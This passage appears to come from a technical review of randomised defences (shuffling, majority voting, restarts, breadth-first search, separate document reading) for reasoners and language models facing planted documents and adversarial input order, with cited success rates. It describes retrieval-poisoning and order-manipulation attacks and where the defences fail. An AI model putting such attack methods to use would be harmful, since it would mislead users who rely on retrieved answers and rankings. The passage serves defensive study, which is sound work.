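| 3 | 2 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.97 |

Voting amplifies whichever answer the reasoner gives most often, and the effect grows with the number of runs. If a reasoner is wrong 60% of the time, a vote over many runs is almost certain to be wrong.

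The table assumes that all the decoys support the same answer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that even if a model is right only 30% of the time, the correct answer can still win the vote if the wrong answers differ from one another. Ordinary mistakes may well differ in this way, but an attacker has a strong incentive to make the decoys agree.

The formula also assumes independent runs. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) gives a rule for how much correlation costs. If N runs have an average error correlation of ρ, they are worth only

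N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent votes. With a correlation of 0.3, eight runs are worth about 2.6. The obvious remedy is to give each run a different strategy, such as working backwards or trying small cases first, but it didn't improve the results on competition mathematics.

*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) models one source of correlation as a shared shock: sometimes all the runs succeed or fail together, and otherwise they are independent. If each run is wrong a third of the time and the shock occurs 30% of the time, a majority vote over three runs has an error rate of 0.28, compared with 0.26 if the runs were always independent. Adding more runs cannot bring the error rate below 0.10.

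A planted document that every run reads would be a shared source of error. Shuffling the material separately for each run makes errors caused by reading order more independent, but it doesn't protect against a document that is convincing wherever it appears.

### Restarting a search that is stuck

Randomness has its best record in programs that check their answers reliably. Gomes, Selman and Kautz (1998), in *Boosting Combinatorial Search Through Randomization*, studied programs that build a solution, such as a sports timetable, piece by piece and backtrack when they reach a contradiction. They changed the programs to pick at random when the heuristic rated several choices as equally or almost equally good, and to start again with new random choices after a set number of backtracks, called the cutoff.

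This works because the length of a run can vary enormously. On one delivery-planning problem, most runs needed more than 100,000 backtracks, while a few succeeded almost at once:

| Cutoff (backtracks) | Runs that succeeded | Average backtracks per solution |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.003% | 147,816 |
| 16 | 0.9% | 1,861 |
| 250 | 1.8% | 13,456 |
| 128,000 | 32% | 307,550 |

The average amount of search needed is roughly the cutoff divided by the success rate. Runs with a cutoff of 16 almost always fail, but each takes so little time that the program can fail over a hundred times and still finish quickly. With this cutoff it took 95 seconds on average, compared with 108 minutes for the original program. Restarts helped much less on a block-stacking problem where run times didn't vary in this way, reducing the time from 30 minutes to 23.

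The best cutoff differs from problem to problem, and Gomes and colleagues found it by trial and error. Luby, Sinclair and Zuckerman had already devised a schedule in 1993 that works without knowing the best cutoff. It uses cutoffs of 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, trying short runs often and long runs occasionally. If the best possible schedule takes time T on average, this one takes at most a constant times T log T. *Faster Motion Planning via Restarts* (2025), which applies the idea to robot movement, adds that no schedule can improve on this in the worst case without knowing how run times vary.

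Randomisation can also help theorem provers. A randomised version of Vampire from 2022 shuffles its input and makes many internal choices at random. On a standard library of problems, with about 15 seconds per attempt, it solved 8,720 problems in every run and another 965 in only some runs. A single random run solved about 9,319 problems on average, slightly fewer than the 9,335 solved with the fixed order. A second run with a new seed solved about 137 that the first had missed.

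These gains are all in speed, since the programs accept only real solutions and valid proofs, whatever order they search in. A program that restarts can still show that no solution exists, provided that the cutoff gradually grows.

These experiments had no attacker, but the results suggest a defence against someone who chooses the order of a solver's input. In the earlier example, only 4% of a query's possible orders fail, but an attacker can usually find a failing order by trying many. If the solver secretly shuffles the query after receiving it, the attacker's choice no longer matters and the failure rate returns to 4%. Two independent shuffles would both fail only 0.16% of the time. Shuffling wouldn't help against planted premises that slow the solver down in every order.

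### What breadth-first search guarantees

Breadth-first search needs neither a secret nor a heuristic. If an acceptable answer exists and each step offers finitely many options, it finds one with the fewest steps. An attacker can't use an inflated score to get a long plan considered earlier.

The price is the number of options. With ten options at each step and an answer six steps deep, the search may have to examine

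1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 + 10,000 + 100,000 + 1,000,000 = 1,111,111

points, counting the start. If each took a language model one second, the search would last almost 13 days. Memory is easier to save than time. The program can search to depth 0, then start again and search to depth 1, and so on, remembering only the path it is on. This examines 1,234,567 points in total, just 11% more.

An attacker can enlarge the search by adding useless options. Ten extra at every step would raise the total from 1.1 million to about 67 million. Go has so many legal moves that a deep search of this kind is impractical even without an attacker.

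An attacker can also easily mislead a breadth-first search that stops at the first answer that passes. Suppose the truth is six steps deep and the attacker plants a decoy three steps deep. The search finds the decoy after at most 1,111 points and stops before reaching the truth, as happened in the planning graph. The guarantee concerns the number of steps, and a false explanation is often simpler than the true one. An attacker may also be able to make the truth deeper, for example by moving a document behind several more links.

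If a decoy and the truth are at the same depth, the reasoner accepts whichever it tests first. It could compare them if it finished the level before answering, but in the example above that would take up to a million more tests on the sixth level.

### Sharing time between search orders

A reasoner can alternate between its heuristic and breadth-first search, as theorem provers do when they select some clauses by weight and others by age. This is called fair interleaving. If one step in six follows breadth-first order, the search reaches every point after at most six times as many steps as pure breadth-first search would need, even if the heuristic is misleading. When the heuristic is good, the extra steps make the search only about 20% longer.

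Interleaving two search orders guarantees that the reasoner will eventually reach the truth if it keeps searching, but the reasoner may stop before then. It will accept a decoy if either order reaches the decoy before any other hypothesis that passes, so an attacker has two chances to put the decoy first.

Gathering all the candidates before judging any of them addresses this more directly:

| Method | When the decoy wins | Main cost |
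|---|---|---|
| Random order, stopping at the first pass | With probability k/(k + m) | Loses the heuristic's guidance |
| Breadth-first, stopping at the first pass | When it takes fewer steps than the truth | Grows exponentially with depth |
| Fair interleaving, stopping at the first pass | When either order reaches it first | A fixed multiple of the time |
| Gathering everything, then choosing the best | When it scores higher than the truth | A complete search |

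A reasoner can rarely gather everything, but it can gather more than it needs. *GRADA* (2025) tested this on language models that answer from retrieved documents, some of which an attacker had planted. The defence retrieved extra documents, reranked them using their similarity to one another, and passed only the top few to the model. The extra documents reduced the attack's success rate from 21% to 10%, although 14% of the planted documents still reached the model. The defence compares every pair of documents, so doubling their number quadruples the work.

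Having the right answer among the candidates is not enough if the reasoner can't recognise it. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models, and at least one of them was right on 98.4% of the questions. Their majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. Even though nobody had planted errors, models that failed on a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

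The pool can also lack the right answer. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) studied methods that replace the majority answer, using three open reasoning models on competition mathematics. Methods that chose among existing answers often had no correct one to choose. Methods that produced new answers corrected some wrong majority answers but replaced some correct ones with wrong ones.

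### Shuffling what a language model reads

For a language model, the simplest form of random search is to shuffle its input several times and combine the answers. *Found in the Middle* (2023) introduced a version for ranking tasks called permutation self-consistency. The model ranks the same list several times, with the items shuffled before each run, and the program then finds the ranking that agrees best with all the results, as measured by Kendall's tau. If the model favours items near the top of the list, that bias should benefit different items in different runs.

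*Hearing the Order* (2025) tested reordering the options given to models that answer multiple-choice questions about audio. Taking a majority vote across rotations of the options improved on the original results, and voting across every possible order improved them further. With four options, rotation takes 4 runs and every order takes 24. With ten options, rotation takes 10 runs and every order takes 3,628,800. The aim was to measure the models more fairly, and the tests did not involve an attacker.

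Repeating a question without shuffling its answer options can hide an order effect. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) examined how often repeated samples agree and included a test that shuffled the options. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, reports that shuffling reduced the accuracy of the majority answer from 50% to 29%. The samples had agreed partly because they favoured the same position, but a vote among them would have looked like independent support for the answer.

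*Ranked by Position* (Zhang, Cheng and Chen, 2026) tested language models that ranked 25 products or films for a user, with an attacker who could change only the order of the list. For each unsuitable item, the attacker tried up to 50 random orders and kept the one that gave it the best rank. On film recommendations, this moved 12% of unsuitable items into the top five when they would normally have ranked lower. For the most vulnerable of the eight models tested on books, the figure was 57%.

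The researchers then tested several defences. Telling the model to ignore the order, in five different styles, had no effect, unlike the instructions to seek opposing evidence that helped some research agents. Training on shuffled lists barely helped on films, lowering the attack's success from 12.0% to 11.7%. Two other methods worked much better. One penalised the model during training whenever two orders of the same list gave different scores, and the other changed the model's design so that order has almost no effect. Ranking quality here is a standard score with a maximum of 1:

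| Defence | Attack success: films, books, fashion | Ranking quality: films, books, fashion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0%, 48.0%, 29.7% | 0.829, 0.618, 0.449 |
| Penalty for inconsistent scores | 0.7%, 6.7%, 4.7% | 0.777, 0.552, 0.424 |
| Order-invariant design | 0.0%, 0.0%, 0.3% | 0.784, 0.510, 0.424 |

Both defences made the rankings somewhat worse, most of all for books. Scoring each film separately also stopped the attack, but lowered ranking quality to 0.763.

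The attack on films succeeded only 2.3% of the time when the attacker used a single random order. If the service reshuffled every list it received, an order the attacker had found by trial and error would no longer help, so the success rate should fall to about that level. An attacker who could choose which ranking to use could still resubmit the list until a favourable one came back.

### Reading documents separately

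A model can also judge each document on its own, so that no document influences how it reads the next. *SilentRetrieval* (2026) tested this defence against an attacker who planted documents that look harmless. The model wrote one answer per document, and the majority decided:

| Defence | Attack success | Response time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 1× |
| Separate answers from 5 documents | 38.2% | not given |
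| Separate answers from 10 documents | 31.4% | not given |
| Combined with two other defences, 5 documents | 25.6% | 6× |
| Combined with two other defences, 10 documents | 21.3% | 11× |

Reading the documents separately means their order hardly matters, but nearly a third of the attacks still succeeded with ten documents. It also makes it harder to answer questions that require combining facts from several documents.

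*PRA-RAG* (2026) defends against planted documents by drawing several sets of three texts from the eight retrieved and combining them into a single summary for the model. In its standard test, one of the eight texts is planted, so a random set of three avoids it 62.5% of the time. With two planted texts, this falls to about 36%, and a simple majority vote over such sets would usually go wrong if a single planted text were enough to mislead the model.

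### Sampling many answers

The most common use of randomness in language models is called self-consistency. The model answers the same question several times, with the input unchanged but some randomness in its choice of words, and the most frequent answer is used. Early gains were large. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* cites an improvement from 56.5% to 74.4% on school-level arithmetic, using 40 samples from the older model PaLM.

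On harder questions, voting can raise average accuracy while making a correct answer less likely on many individual questions. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) drew 64 samples from each of two small models on 198 graduate-level science questions. Voting raised the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B from 34.2% to 36.9% and that of Llama-3-8B from 27.3% to 31.3%. But it lowered the chance of a correct answer on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama, through the same effect that turned 0.60 into 0.65 above. On the worst question, Qwen's chance of a correct answer fell by 47 percentage points.

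A model could avoid these losses with a reliable signal of when to vote. Bahuguna tested agreement between samples and the model's confidence in its words as signals, but neither worked noticeably better than always voting. Even on the questions where Llama's samples agreed most, the majority answer was right only 28.6% of the time.

Reasoning before answering has two opposite effects on voting. Althoubi ran the same Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on and off. With reasoning, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match in all ten comparisons, which makes wrong answers harder to outvote. For the smaller model on a set of mathematics problems, the chance of a match rose from 38% to 51%. But reasoning also made the models wrong less often, and the number of questions they usually got wrong fell by a factor of 2.7 on average. The two effects roughly cancelled out. On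 the mathematics problems, going from one sample to eight removed about a quarter of the errors with or without reasoning.

Giving confident answers more weight didn't help either. None of 280 combinations of method, model and question set did significantly better than a plain majority vote. In *Disagreement-Based Cross-Model Routing for Implicit Video Question Answering* (2026), a vote over three runs of Gemini scored 77.38, below the 78.54 of a single ordinary run, because the runs often misread a video in the same way.

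These sampling experiments had no attacker. An attacker who plants the same convincing decoy in every run would make the errors across runs even more correlated. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* compares sampling with letting one agent think for longer on the same total budget. In the cases it plots, sampling does better when the correlation between runs is 0 or 0.2, and longer thinking does better when it is 0.5 or 0.8. This result comes from a simplified model, and longer thinking may not help an agent that keeps returning to the same planted page.

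### Branching within a chain of reasoning

A program can branch at each step of the reasoning instead of sampling whole answers. The model proposes several next steps, a scoring model rates them, and the program continues with the best few. Some versions go level by level, like breadth-first search, but discard most of each level. With ten proposals per step and five survivors, six steps require rating only 260 partial solutions instead of a million or more. However, the search is no longer guaranteed to examine every option. If the scoring model ranks the first step towards the correct answer sixth, the search discards that step and never returns to it. An attacker who can influence the ratings can cause this.

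Two papers bear on whether branching from the middle of a chain of reasoning works better than starting again. *Expanding LLM Reasoning* (2026) restarted models from every stored point in their chains and found that some points were much better places to restart than others. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) made a stricter comparison by giving fresh attempts the same total number of tokens as the original chain and its continuation together. Fresh attempts failed to match continuing from the chain in only 1 of 178 cases. For one of the two models, failures disappeared as the budget grew, while for the other they remained.

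Neither experiment involved an attacker, but fresh attempts have an extra advantage against one. In the planning experiments described earlier, much of the early decoy's influence came from the agent's own notes, which a restart discards. But if the agent still reads the planted document first, it may well write the same notes again, so a restart would need to shuffle the agent's material as well as clear its memory.
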